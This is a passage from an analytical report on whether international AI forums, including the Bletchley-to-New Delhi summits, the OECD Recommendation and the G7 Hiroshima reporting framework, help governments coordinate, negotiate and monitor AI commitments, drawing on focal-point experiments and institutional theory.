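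Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, found a setting in which cues still helped players coordinate when their interests partly conflicted. Each player had a base on a grid and claimed one or more discs worth money. If both players claimed the same disc, neither earned anything. In some games one disc lay near each base, so each player could take the closer one. In others both discs were equally far from both bases, which left no useful cue. The table gives the share of the available money that players could expect to earn.

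| Values of the two discs | With the closeness cue | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

The cue made a significant difference except when the discs were worth 10 and 1. The confidence thresholds from the template game help explain the decline. With values of 6 and 5, a player whose nearer disc is worth less should still take it if the other player is more than 55 per cent likely to do the same. Between 76 and 78 per cent of players took the nearer disc, so following the cue made sense even for the disadvantaged player. With values of 8 and 3, the threshold is 73 per cent, but only 62 to 66 per cent took the nearer disc, so a disadvantaged player who knew this would have done better to ignore the cue.

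Choosing a common AI text is closer to the X and Y game, because governments have to pick the same thing rather than divide things up. The experiment with the less encouraging result is therefore more relevant, but a neutral option can help. *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden in which players chose among three options that paid (10, 9), (9, 10) and (9, 9). Although the equal option gave neither player the top payoff, 69 per cent chose it. When the third option paid (9, 8) instead, only 5.6 per cent did. A text that favours nobody may therefore attract governments that would not accept each other's drafts, if it is about as useful to them as those drafts.

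Uncertainty about who gains does not seem to make people more accommodating. Isoni and colleagues expected that it would, because players who cannot see a conflict have less reason to fight. In their 2019 experiment, players who knew only their own payoffs coordinated no better than players who knew that their interests conflicted. Players who did not know which of the game's discs was worth more to whom did better, though not as well as players with no conflict.

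Earning less than a partner bothers people less than giving up the option they prefer. In what Isoni and colleagues call the pizza night game, the same player earns more whichever option the pair match on, and the players' preferences don't conflict. Pairs in this game agreed more often than pairs with conflicting preferences, even when one player earned 17 and the other 4. A developing country might thus accept a reporting form that benefits richer countries more, but resist that form if it preferred a different one.

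All these players made one-off choices for small sums, and most could not talk to each other, whereas governments usually can. In a 2014 experiment covered by the same review, players had 90 seconds to make and answer proposals. They left very little money unclaimed and divided it as evenly as they could. The position of the discs mattered only when several divisions were equally good by those standards, and then it affected who got the larger share. So in an open negotiation, a prominent text may do little more than break ties. It could matter more when a ministry or company has to choose a form without consulting the others choosing one.

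Talk also gives an advantage to whoever speaks first. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) used a game in which matching gave one player 600 points and the other 200. One player got the outcome she preferred 19 per cent of the time when both chose at the same time without communicating. This rose to 62 per cent when she chose first, even though the other player could not see her choice, and to 96 per cent when she could send one non-binding message. If governments behave similarly, the first to publish a workable template gains a large advantage.

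Sitzia and Zheng (2019) found that pairs of people deciding together chose the focal option more often than individuals did, which is encouraging because governments decide through teams. However, *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024) reports that players readily settled on a distinctive option when all the options were obscure, but not when some were prominent. Governments may therefore find it harder to settle on any one AI text when several are famous.

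### Institutions and power

Schelling's river was there before the armies arrived, but Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast argued in 1993 that institutions can also construct a focal point where none exists. Their example, which Martin and Simmons summarise, was the European Community's plan for a single market. Governments could have opened their markets in several ways. The European Court of Justice singled out mutual recognition, which means that a product lawfully on sale in one member country can generally be sold in the others. That rule suited some members better than others, but they accepted it because failing to complete the market would have been worse for all of them.

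Garrett and Weingast treated the possible schemes as roughly equal in efficiency and paid little attention to conflict over who would gain. Anne-Marie Burley and Walter Mattli criticised them on both points. The case is also an easy one for the theory, because the court had legal authority over the members. The Basle banking committee, whose standards are not legally binding, is a closer parallel to the AI forums. Martin and Simmons credit it with helping countries coordinate their banking rules when several solutions were plausible.

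Krasner gave power a much larger role. In a 1991 study of international communications, including the allocation of radio frequencies, he argued that states often find it easier to identify mutually beneficial deals than to choose among them. Many deals may be efficient, meaning that no other deal would make one state better off without making another worse off. A powerful state can decide who takes part in the talks, set the rules (including who moves first) or change what the others stand to gain. In the template game, the first state could refuse to admit companies that report on template B. The second state would then choose A under pressure, and the forum that published A would deserve little credit.

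An institution can still matter after powerful states get the arrangement they want. Martin and Simmons suggest that it may make that arrangement harder for challengers to undo, which would explain why a strong state bothers with an institution. They also point out that the fairness of institutions needs as much scrutiny as their efficiency if they preserve whatever the strongest states preferred.

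James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) combines the two kinds of problem. In his account, states first bargain over which deal to make and then have to enforce it. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, the deal is easier to enforce because a cheater has more to lose, but harder to reach because whoever wins better terms will enjoy them for longer.

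In the template game, for example, suppose the payoffs arrive every year. The second state can accept template A now, or hold out for one year with no common template in the hope that the first state gives in. If the template will last ten years, accepting now brings 10 × 2 = 20. Holding out brings nothing in the first year, then 27 over the next nine if the first state gives in, or 18 if it does not and the second state then accepts A. Holding out is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 22 per cent. If the template will last only three years, holding out is never worthwhile.

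A text that governments can easily revise should therefore cause less fighting over its first version. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal 2001), which draws together eight studies of how states design institutions, offers some support. Four of the studies looked at whether states choose more flexible arrangements when they disagree more about who should gain, and three found that they do. The G7 called its Hiroshima principles a "living document", which may have made them easier to accept. But frequent revision makes it harder to know which version others will use.

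Koremenos and colleagues also report James Morrow's finding that broad membership in treaties on prisoners of war helped because joining signalled that a state accepted a particular set of rules. A signature can thus make a state's behaviour easier to predict, but only if the text is specific enough to follow, and most AI summit declarations are not.

### Tests for a focal text

For an AI text to be focal, parties who had no part in writing it should use it, in addition to any signatures it has, since its drafters may stick to it out of pride or consistency. Using a text means relying on it for a practical purpose, such as writing a law or designing a company's report. If a parliament outside the OECD copied the OECD's definition of an AI system into a statute, that would be stronger evidence that the definition is focal than a minister's praise.

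The users should also have had alternatives, such as a rival forum's text or a government's own draft. If only one text covers a subject, people may use it for lack of anything else. Pressure can make an alternative unusable, so it helps to check whether governments that depend little on the text's sponsors have also chosen the text.

Finally, users should expect others to use the text, and choose it partly for that reason. This is the hardest condition to establish. Sometimes the evidence is an official explanation that mentions compatibility with other countries' rules, or a company's decision to adopt a form before any government requires it because it expects several to do so. Users' responses to a revised text can also be evidence. When most governments move to a new version, one that keeps the old wording probably chose the text for its content, while one that moves because the others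 have was probably trying to match them.

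## Whether the forums make agreements cheaper to negotiate and draft

Before a text can become focal, governments have to write and agree to it. If the AI forums reduce that work, later declarations should reuse wording from earlier ones, and governments should settle them faster. The summit series is a good test because its hosts keep asking many of the same governments to sign. The EU and 26 of the 28 countries at Bletchley (all but Nigeria and Türkiye) also appear on the final list of New Delhi endorsers published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

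### What carried over from one summit to the next

Hosts have reused very little. Each built its declaration around its own priorities, and since Seoul the language about danger has grown milder.

| | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Severe risks, with thresholds to follow | Risks to "information integrity" | Neither "risk" nor "safety" appears |
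| The word "inclusive" | Six times | In the title of the leaders' declaration | In the title | Absent |
| Earlier summits | None to mention | Follows on from Bletchley | Commends Bletchley and Seoul | Names none |
| Next step | Meet again in 2024 | Proposals on thresholds before Paris | Follow-up at other bodies' meetings | "Continued cooperation" |

One sentence in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* does seem to have been reused. In 2023 governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The resemblance may be accidental. If it isn't, whoever adapted the sentence kept the half that was easy to agree on and replaced the half that governments might have argued about, so the reuse saved little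 negotiation.

The Paris summit offers a better example. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is a copy of the summit text sent to member governments three days before the meeting. A footnote limits the text to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Governments could have argued for weeks about military AI, but the drafters avoided the subject by citing the approach of earlier summits. This is a small reduction in transaction costs of the kind Keohane described.

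### The Paris statement and the two refusals

The EU side of the Paris negotiation took about nine weeks. According to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European Commission had a mandate to negotiate from 2 December 2024, and the final version was ready by 4 February. Member governments then voted in writing. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that every delegation voted in favour and that the vote closed on 6 February, after two extensions and four days before the summit opened.

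Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated 30 January. The drafters made only two substantive changes in the final week, between that draft and the version of 7 February. They added the footnote on civil uses and replaced a sentence about discussions in other forums with one about "mapping" existing areas of AI governance.

Outsiders could foresee trouble from the draft. Transformer doubted that the new Trump administration would sign a text so concerned with diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, thought that signing would not be in the administration's interests, and that Britain should strongly consider declining if the US did. Both governments declined to sign.

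The Americans had reportedly objected to references to "sustainable and inclusive AI", according to The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*. Vice President JD Vance, who led the delegation, warned in Paris against "excessive regulation" (DW, 2025). Earlier US administrations had accepted similar language. The Biden administration endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which contained the phrase "inclusive AI". Trump's first administration joined the OECD's AI Recommendation in 2019, and the first principle in that text covers inclusive growth and sustainable development. The words had become unacceptable because American politics had changed, and no drafting procedure could have prevented that.

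Britain's complaint was almost the opposite. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* quotes a spokesperson as saying the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance", and ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports a second objection, that it failed to address national security. More preparation might have satisfied the British, but firmer language on global governance would have made the text even harder for the Americans to accept. Britain may also have wanted to stay close to Washington, as Bradley had suggested it should, though its stated reasons don't show whether this influenced its decision.

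Unwillingness, rather than transaction costs, kept the United States from signing. The text was finished, the vice president was in the city and dozens of other governments were ready to sign, so signing would have taken almost no further diplomatic effort.

### A quicker text in New Delhi

The EU had less time to prepare for New Delhi. The Council of the EU's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026) dates from 15 January, five weeks before the summit. By 10 February member governments had a "revised" text, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which still used "A", "B" and "C" as placeholders for the endorsing countries. The declaration that India published differs from this text only in spelling, grammar and punctuation. The EU's part of the work therefore took less than four weeks.

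That is less than half the time Paris took, but India's text was also much less demanding, so the shorter talks are weak evidence of lower negotiating costs. Negotiators had also softened the text during the talks. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), an advisory firm's account, reports that a proposed "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, became the "Trusted AI Commons". The declaration omits the word "inclusivity", even though it was a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, and the word "sustainable". The Americans had reportedly disliked both words in Paris.

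One explanation is that India had learned from France's experience which words would keep the United States from signing. If so, the failure in Paris made the next negotiation easier, but India could have learned the same thing from press reports or by asking the American embassy.

The final list has 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It includes Iran and Israel, as well as Russia and Ukraine. Some governments signed with reservations about the wider package. According to DGA Group, the EU endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support from particular projects it thought duplicated the UN's work. The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, said his government opposed any international mandate to govern AI. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets the American signature as a sign that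 Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while rejecting formal structures.

The declaration came out a day late, probably because India was collecting signatures rather than negotiating, since the wording was the same as on 10 February. Arab News reported in *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) that on Friday, when the declaration was due, India's IT minister said more than 70 parties had signed and he hoped to pass 80. By the time it appeared on Saturday, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, according to TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026).

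### Writing and revising at the OECD

The OECD was slower than summit hosts, taking a year to develop and adopt its first text. According to its background notes to the Recommendation, the expert group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. It met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The digital policy committee turned the group's proposals into a draft in March, two months before ministers adopted it.

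The savings came later, when members could revise the text one part at a time. In 2023 they rewrote the definition of an AI system without changing the principles, even though the definition determines which systems all the principles cover. They updated the principles six months later. The summit hosts, by contrast, produced five main texts in less than 28 months, and none is an amended version of another.

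A standing text also gives governments fewer occasions to object. A new administration that dislikes the OECD's wording has to leave or demand a change. Each summit declaration needs new signatures, so an election in an important country can reopen questions that earlier governments had settled. This may be the OECD's biggest drafting advantage over the summits, and it comes more from having a durable text than from having skilled staff.

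The comparison favors the OECD in some respects. Its wealthy members, like the governments Moravcsik studied, could probably bargain well without much help, which is less true of the 90 countries on India's list. They also did not have to win over China. Both revisions took place before Trump returned to office, so the procedure has not yet been tested against the American position that caused the trouble in Paris.

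### How a summit might save effort

Most simply, a forum saves effort by letting governments talk all together instead of in pairs. Without one, a government would realistically send round a draft and collect comments, rather than wait for the 406 bilateral conversations needed to cover every pairing of the 29 participants at Bletchley. The summit hosts did roughly the same anyway. The UK government (2023) announced the Bletchley Declaration on the first of the summit's two days, while the talks were still going on. In Paris and New Delhi, too, officials had settled the text before leaders met.

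Meeting in person may do more to help governments find partners. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes a network through which AI safety institutes in nine countries and the European AI Office cooperate on research and testing. All nine countries had attended the Bletchley summit. The summits are most likely to have made a difference for Kenya and Singapore, which belong to neither the G7 nor the OECD. The other members had plenty of chances to meet elsewhere.

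There is better evidence that summits work as deadlines, especially for companies. A ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament says Britain used the months before Bletchley to encourage leading AI developers to publish their safety policies. At Seoul, sixteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). They agreed to use the Paris summit to present their plans for managing severe risks. Velasco and colleagues argue that the regular schedule was essential in turning early discussions into firm commitments. They are well informed but not disinterested, because they drew on a workshop with organisers of past summits and several work in organisations close to the series.

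Just before the Bletchley summit, the White House also issued an executive order on AI, the G7 released its code of conduct, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, named its first director. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) credits the summit with spurring this activity. The summit may have affected the timing, but the G7 had been working on its code since May and the White House had its own reasons to act. A deadline can bring forward a decision that someone was going to make anyway, which saves some effort but does not create a new agreement.

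Governments also had a deadline in Paris, for their proposals on risk thresholds, but they missed it. Each company could write its safety plan alone, whereas governments had to agree with one another. A deadline also helps only if someone with influence over the meeting still cares about what is due, and the head of the Paris summit, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic AI risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer.

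Leaders' attention has a similar weakness. A president or prime minister can quickly overrule a reluctant ministry, and Velasco and colleagues believe that high-level interest strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies. But leaders have other business at a summit. CSIS notes that France used the Paris meeting to announce more than €109 billion in AI investment. France's report to other EU governments, the Council of the EU's *AI and follow-up of the AI Action Summit* (2025), called the event "a diplomatic success, but also an economic one". In New Delhi, the Indian conglomerate Reliance pledged $110 billion and Adani pledged $100 billion, according to DGA Group. A host that expects such investment has a reason to prefer a text that everyone will sign readily.

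When companies attend a forum, governments can get answers to their requests through fewer intermediaries. At New Delhi, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and India's Sarvam AI agreed to build better evidence on AI's economic effects, using anonymised data, and to extend safety testing to more languages. These promises are modest, but they closely match India's needs, and India would probably have found it harder to get them from each company separately.

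Governments can also get promises from AI companies without an international summit. On 29 September 2026 Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House and announced an accord under which they would set up safety controls and submit them to internal and independent external reviews, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026). The American government has many other ways to put pressure on companies based in the United States. Britain and India have fewer, so those two governments benefit more from an event that executives want to attend.

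Finally, the forums could make agreements easier to negotiate by letting governments trade concessions across issues. The broad agendas of Paris and New Delhi should have helped with this, but in Paris the extra subjects seem to have made agreement harder by giving the Americans more to object to. Velasco and colleagues had warned a month earlier that a wide scope could entangle the summits in broader social and regulatory disputes.

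During the week of the New Delhi summit, India signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, and the United States endorsed India's declaration. This could have been an exchange, but DGA Group, which reports both events, does not suggest that it was. The EU's behaviour is evidence against linkage. It could sign India's declaration without committing itself to the disputed projects because the two were separate.

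### A crowded calendar

Governments have to weigh these savings against the work of taking part. In the EU, even a text without legal force goes to member governments twice. The Commission consults them before it enters the discussions, and they must also approve the result, which is why the Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) is headed "2nd step". Each new summit text starts the process again.

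The forums also compete for the same officials. Tanner and colleagues list the main meetings of summer 2026:

| Dates | Meeting | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 15–17 June | G7 summit | Évian |
| 25–26 June | Pax Silica summit | Washington |
| 6–7 July | First UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Geneva |
| 6–10 July | Forum of the World Summit on the Information Society | Geneva |
| 7–10 July | AI for Good Global Summit | Geneva |
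| 17–20 July | World AI Conference and a high-level governance meeting | Shanghai |
| 23–25 July | Ministerial and other digital meetings of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) | China |

Not every government attends all of these. The G7 invited only five partner countries to Évian, and APEC's membership is regional. But even a small country that wanted to follow just the three Geneva events and the Shanghai conference would face 15 days of meetings within nine calendar days. One official could not cover them all, because all three Geneva events were in session on 7 July. Holding those three in the same city saved on flights, and governments with a permanent mission in Geneva could send people who already lived there.

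Preparing for a forum takes longer than attending it. Six months of consultations before the Global Dialogue produced over 1,500 written submissions. An official who spent ten minutes on each would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. Large delegations can divide up the reading, while small ones have to rely on somebody else's summary. A fair summary saves them time, but what it leaves out can matter, because governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

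Governments also have to decide whether to take sides at these meetings. At the Pax Silica summit, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring rapid growth in AI. Three weeks later in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. A foreign ministry with one or two people working on AI had to assess both texts in the same summer as the UN meeting. Reading and comparing rival texts is a transaction cost that the forums create.

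Velasco and colleagues note that administrative burdens fall particularly on countries with limited resources. At a summit, the host does the drafting, which saves these countries work they could hardly do alone. But if they are too busy to comment on the draft, they give up their influence over the result. Many small countries may sign a declaration whether or not they had any influence over it.

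Next year's calendar is at least as full, with the second UN dialogue in New York in May 2027 and the next AI summit in Geneva in June. In terms of the earlier break-even example, each additional forum adds a set-up cost, and governments that feel obliged to attend them all pay a share of each.

### When interests are the obstacle

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) blame the failure of AI governance on the main players' conflicting aims. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published in March by the London research institute Chatham House, they argue that better-designed summits and clearer principles cannot resolve that conflict.

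They start with the two leading powers, arguing that the United States has no reason to restrain its companies through an international agreement when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' models and training methods. Other governments depend on one or both countries for technology and would rather secure access than demand limits. Companies know far more about their systems than regulators do, and they have commercial reasons to keep it that way. Wilkinson and colleagues add that governments increasingly disagree about basic facts, including what AI can do and whom to trust to assess it.

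In effect, they deny that worthwhile agreements exist, at least on the most capable systems, and if none exist, making negotiation easier achieves nothing. The American refusal to sign in Paris fits this account well, as does New Delhi, where both powers signed once the text no longer required anything difficult of them.

The argument is weaker as a judgement on AI agreements in general. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that limited coordination is possible in narrow areas, and the company commitments at Seoul and New Delhi are examples. Those companies were probably willing to promise something, and the summits gave them a date, an audience and competitors making the same promise. A company that publishes a safety plan alone may take on a burden that its rivals avoid, so having sixteen sign together could have changed the decision as well as speeding it up. This is a reasonable reply to the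 claim that summits achieve nothing, but it does not answer the point about the United States and China, since neither government gave up anything when the companies signed.

Even the Chatham House proposals depend partly on transaction costs. Wilkinson and colleagues expect serious cooperation only after an AI crisis, such as a financial collapse or the loss of control over a system. They want governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks now, including agreed limits on unacceptable risks, because the chance to act may be brief. Drafting costs would matter a great deal then, because governments would want an agreement but have very little time to write one. Negotiators would find few usable clauses in the Paris or New Delhi texts. They would need something like the missing proposals on risk thresholds.

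## Whether the forums make promises cheaper to check

Once governments have agreed on an AI text, they need a way to check whether anyone is acting on it. Moravcsik suspected that the transaction costs of monitoring are often higher than those of bargaining. The most developed attempt to reduce monitoring costs is the Hiroshima reporting framework, the OECD's questionnaire on the G7's code of conduct. Because the code is for developers, the framework monitors companies rather than governments. It can show whether a forum makes companies easier to check, but not whether the G7 governments are keeping their promises to each other.

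### How the reporting framework works

G7 ministers meeting in Trento, Italy, in March 2024 promised to introduce "tools and mechanisms for monitoring" the code, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group. The monitoring would cover only organisations that volunteered. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from companies, academics and civil society, and tested it with 20 organisations in ten countries between July and September 2024. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), a G7 summary of the trial, shows that governments were already concerned about the burden of reporting. They planned to compare the draft with existing reporting schemes, remove duplication where possible and provide an online form.

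The OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025 and asked for the first reports by 15 April. The original form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections: risk assessment, security, public documentation, internal governance, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. Only one question needs just a yes or no. Some require specific answers, such as how a company protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and whether it has a programme to detect threats from insiders. Others let a company promote itself, such as a request for examples of work with community groups on "the world's greatest challenges".

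According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that an organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They then publish the answers in full without assessing whether they are true. The organisation must attest that its answers are accurate and report again every year. The OECD may ask for supporting information that it does not publish, and may remove an organisation from its list of participants for missing the annual deadline, giving false information or acting contrary to its report. Since staff do not verify the answers, they would probably learn of a false one from somebody else, such as a journalist or a former employee.

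An organisation is eligible only if its country belongs to the OECD or GPAI, or adheres to the OECD's AI Recommendation. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an outside review published by Brookings, points out that this rule excludes companies from up to 13 countries whose governments have joined the Hiroshima Friends Group, including Indonesia, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The rule also appears to exclude companies based in China.

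The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a second pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to OECD (2026), the new form distinguishes between companies that develop models, those that build applications and those that use other companies' systems, so that each can focus on the relevant questions. It also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, similar to the mix Bogen and colleagues had recommended in January, along with separate guidance for different kinds of company. The OECD still does not check the answers.

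### Who reports

The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, said at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that 25 organisations in nine countries had submitted reports, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). By 30 November the OECD's public list had 60 reports, 35 of them under version 2.0. Sixteen organisations, apparently including Google, had reported under both versions, so the 60 reports came from 44 organisations in 11 countries.

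| Country | Reports under the first version | Reports under version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Much of the increase is due to France, which held the G7 presidency when the new version came out. The list now includes RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea has reported twice. These organisations may have useful experience to share, but the G7 wrote its code mainly for developers of the most advanced systems. More reports from users do not make those developers easier to check.

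Several important developers are missing. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies have not reported at all. Mistral, France's leading model developer, pledged in May to use the new form but had not published a report by the end of November. Amazon made the same pledge, but its only report dates from October 2025. Their absence doesn't mean they have worse safety practices, but a voluntary scheme gives readers no information about companies that choose not to report.

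Anyone can check whether organisations have kept their pledges to report. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies that committed to reporting when the framework opened in 2025. All 13 reported, 12 by 23 April and Amazon six months later. In May 2026 more than 50 organisations pledged to use version 2.0, but only about 20 had published a report by the end of November. Nine organisations from the first round have gone more than a year without a new report. The OECD's rules allow it to remove them from its list of participants, although their old reports are still online.

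### One company's answers

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows that a report can answer every question and still contain little information. Of its 39 answers, 33 do little more than direct the reader to pages on the company's website. For example, Anthropic answers the question about how it tests whether a model is fit to leave development only by referring to a section of its "Transparency Hub". It answers the five-part question on security in the same way.

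In the other six answers, Anthropic says that it uses incident reports to identify risks, publishes documentation with each new model and tells users that they are dealing with an AI. It says that all its staff receive security training and learn about its policy for responding to dangerous capabilities, and that it has signed an agreement to share information about threats with other members of the Frontier Model Forum. These claims are specific enough that an insider could contradict them if they were false.

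The report does not give the company's test results, say how many incidents it had or show whether its safeguards worked. Some of this may be in the linked documents. Technical documentation for a single model can be far more detailed than an answer to a general questionnaire, and a company that has already published it has little reason to repeat it. But linking leaves the reader to find the relevant passage and compare it with other companies' pages. Bogen and colleagues also warn that linked pages may change, which makes it hard to establish what a company claimed when it reported.

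Anthropic's report is among the shortest at ten pages, while Microsoft's is 60. Bogen and colleagues found that a third of the first 24 submissions relied heavily on external links, and that large companies with plenty of published material did so more than small ones. As a result, the companies that could disclose the most sometimes filled in the form with the least detail.

### What the reviews found

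The 24 reports in Bogen and colleagues' appendix come to exactly 500 pages, not counting the linked documents. Few officials or customers will read them all, so most of the benefit depends on someone else reading them. The OECD did this first in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, which covered the 20 reports then available.

The OECD's own summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, describes varied practices. Developers of highly capable models reported thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies selling to the public tended to publish documents about their models, while those selling to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted technical methods such as watermarks. Some participants found that the exercise clarified responsibilities within their own company. The OECD acknowledged that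 organisations answered in different ways, which sometimes made comparison difficult.

The outside reviewers were more critical. Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and similar channels, so the survey does not represent the whole industry. Thirteen organisations described company-wide policies, ten mixed these with information about particular models, and one concentrated on models. Most did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do. The organisations described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results.

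Bogen and colleagues concluded that the answers were "high-level and difficult to verify", and blamed the questions as well as the companies. If a form asks whether a company has a privacy policy, most companies will just answer that they do. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all donate to Brookings, and one of the ten researchers has since joined Amazon's cloud business. The review was mainly critical of the companies, so these ties are less of a concern than they would be if it had praised them.

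The new form seems to have made comparison easier. The OECD's summary of the 2025 reports uses words such as "many" and "a small number", whereas the first analyses of version 2.0 give counts. OECD's *Inside AI risk management* draws on 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026. OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, finds that 26 of those 31 organisations build or use AI agents. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. A regulator could use these figures to decide where to ask further questions. However, they are based on what organisations say they do, so they cannot show how well the practices work.

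The full analysis will take longer. The OECD planned to base it on reports received by 1 September 2026 but has extended the cut-off to 15 January 2027.

### From self-report to inspection

Self-reporting is the weakest of several ways to monitor a promise. Outsiders can also compare reports, an auditor can examine the evidence behind a report, or officials can inspect the company. Each method gives readers more reason to believe the result than the one before it, but takes more work.

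| Method | Who does the extra work | Who can check more cheaply | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The company | Readers, who find its claims in one place | Whether the claims are true |
| Comparison | The OECD or outside researchers | Readers, who no longer need to study every report | Whether the claims are true, and anything that every company leaves out |
| Outside audit | The auditor and the company | Customers and governments that trust the auditor | Anything the auditor did not examine |
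| Inspection | Officials and the company | Other governments that trust the inspectors | Anything the company or its government conceals |

An answer that is easy to give may be weak evidence. Suppose half of all developers test their models properly, and all of these report that they do. If 90 per cent of the other developers make the same claim, a reader who sees it should raise the probability that a developer tests properly from 50 per cent to only about 53 per cent (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45)). If an auditor cut that share to 10 per cent, the same answer would raise the probability to about 91 per cent. A company could mislead readers without lying, for example by reporting that it uses red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, after a single afternoon of it.

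A company with good practices has no convincing way to distinguish itself from one that merely describes them well. This is the problem of Akerlof's used-car market, which Keohane applied to governments. A company with good practices might therefore welcome comparison or an audit. But when researchers who interviewed 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants strongly objected, according to OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework: Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*. They feared that simple rankings would discourage participation and reward companies for presentation. Companies that would score badly also have a self-interested reason to object, but the concern is reasonable while nobody verifies the answers, because a score would then measure how well a company writes.

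Bogen and colleagues suggest a smaller change. Companies would say whether an independent auditor has reviewed any part of a report and, if so, who did it, when, and what they found. Readers could then see which claims someone outside the company has checked. An audit can reduce the total work of checking, since one examination replaces many, but the company has to pay for it and open its records. Companies may decide that a voluntary listing is not worth the expense and scrutiny.

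Inspection is the most burdensome way to check a promise, and the expense may matter less than the risk of exposing a company's models and training methods, which are valuable secrets. A forum could draft inspection rules and train inspectors and still not overcome the political objection that Wilkinson and colleagues expect from China.

How much checking governments need depends on the kind of promise. Self-reports may be enough for a coordination problem, such as choosing a common template, because nobody gains by lying about which template they use. For a promise to hold back a dangerous model, governments may need something closer to inspection, because the companies and governments with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to give reassuring answers.

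At the panel in New Delhi, Cormann went beyond self-reporting when he said that "we" should occasionally slow down to "test, monitor, audit, share information". The reporting framework is mainly a way to share information.

### Whether one template saves effort

Supporters of the framework argue that a common form spares companies from answering similar questions for many governments. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* (2024) presents compatible rules among the G7 countries as a way to avoid duplicate compliance costs. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Paula Goldman of the software company Salesforce similarly regards conflicting national rules as the main threat to responsible AI and a common framework as part of the remedy. Salesforce has a stake in the framework because it sells AI products in many countries and helped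 develop the new form, but that also means it knows what the duplication costs.

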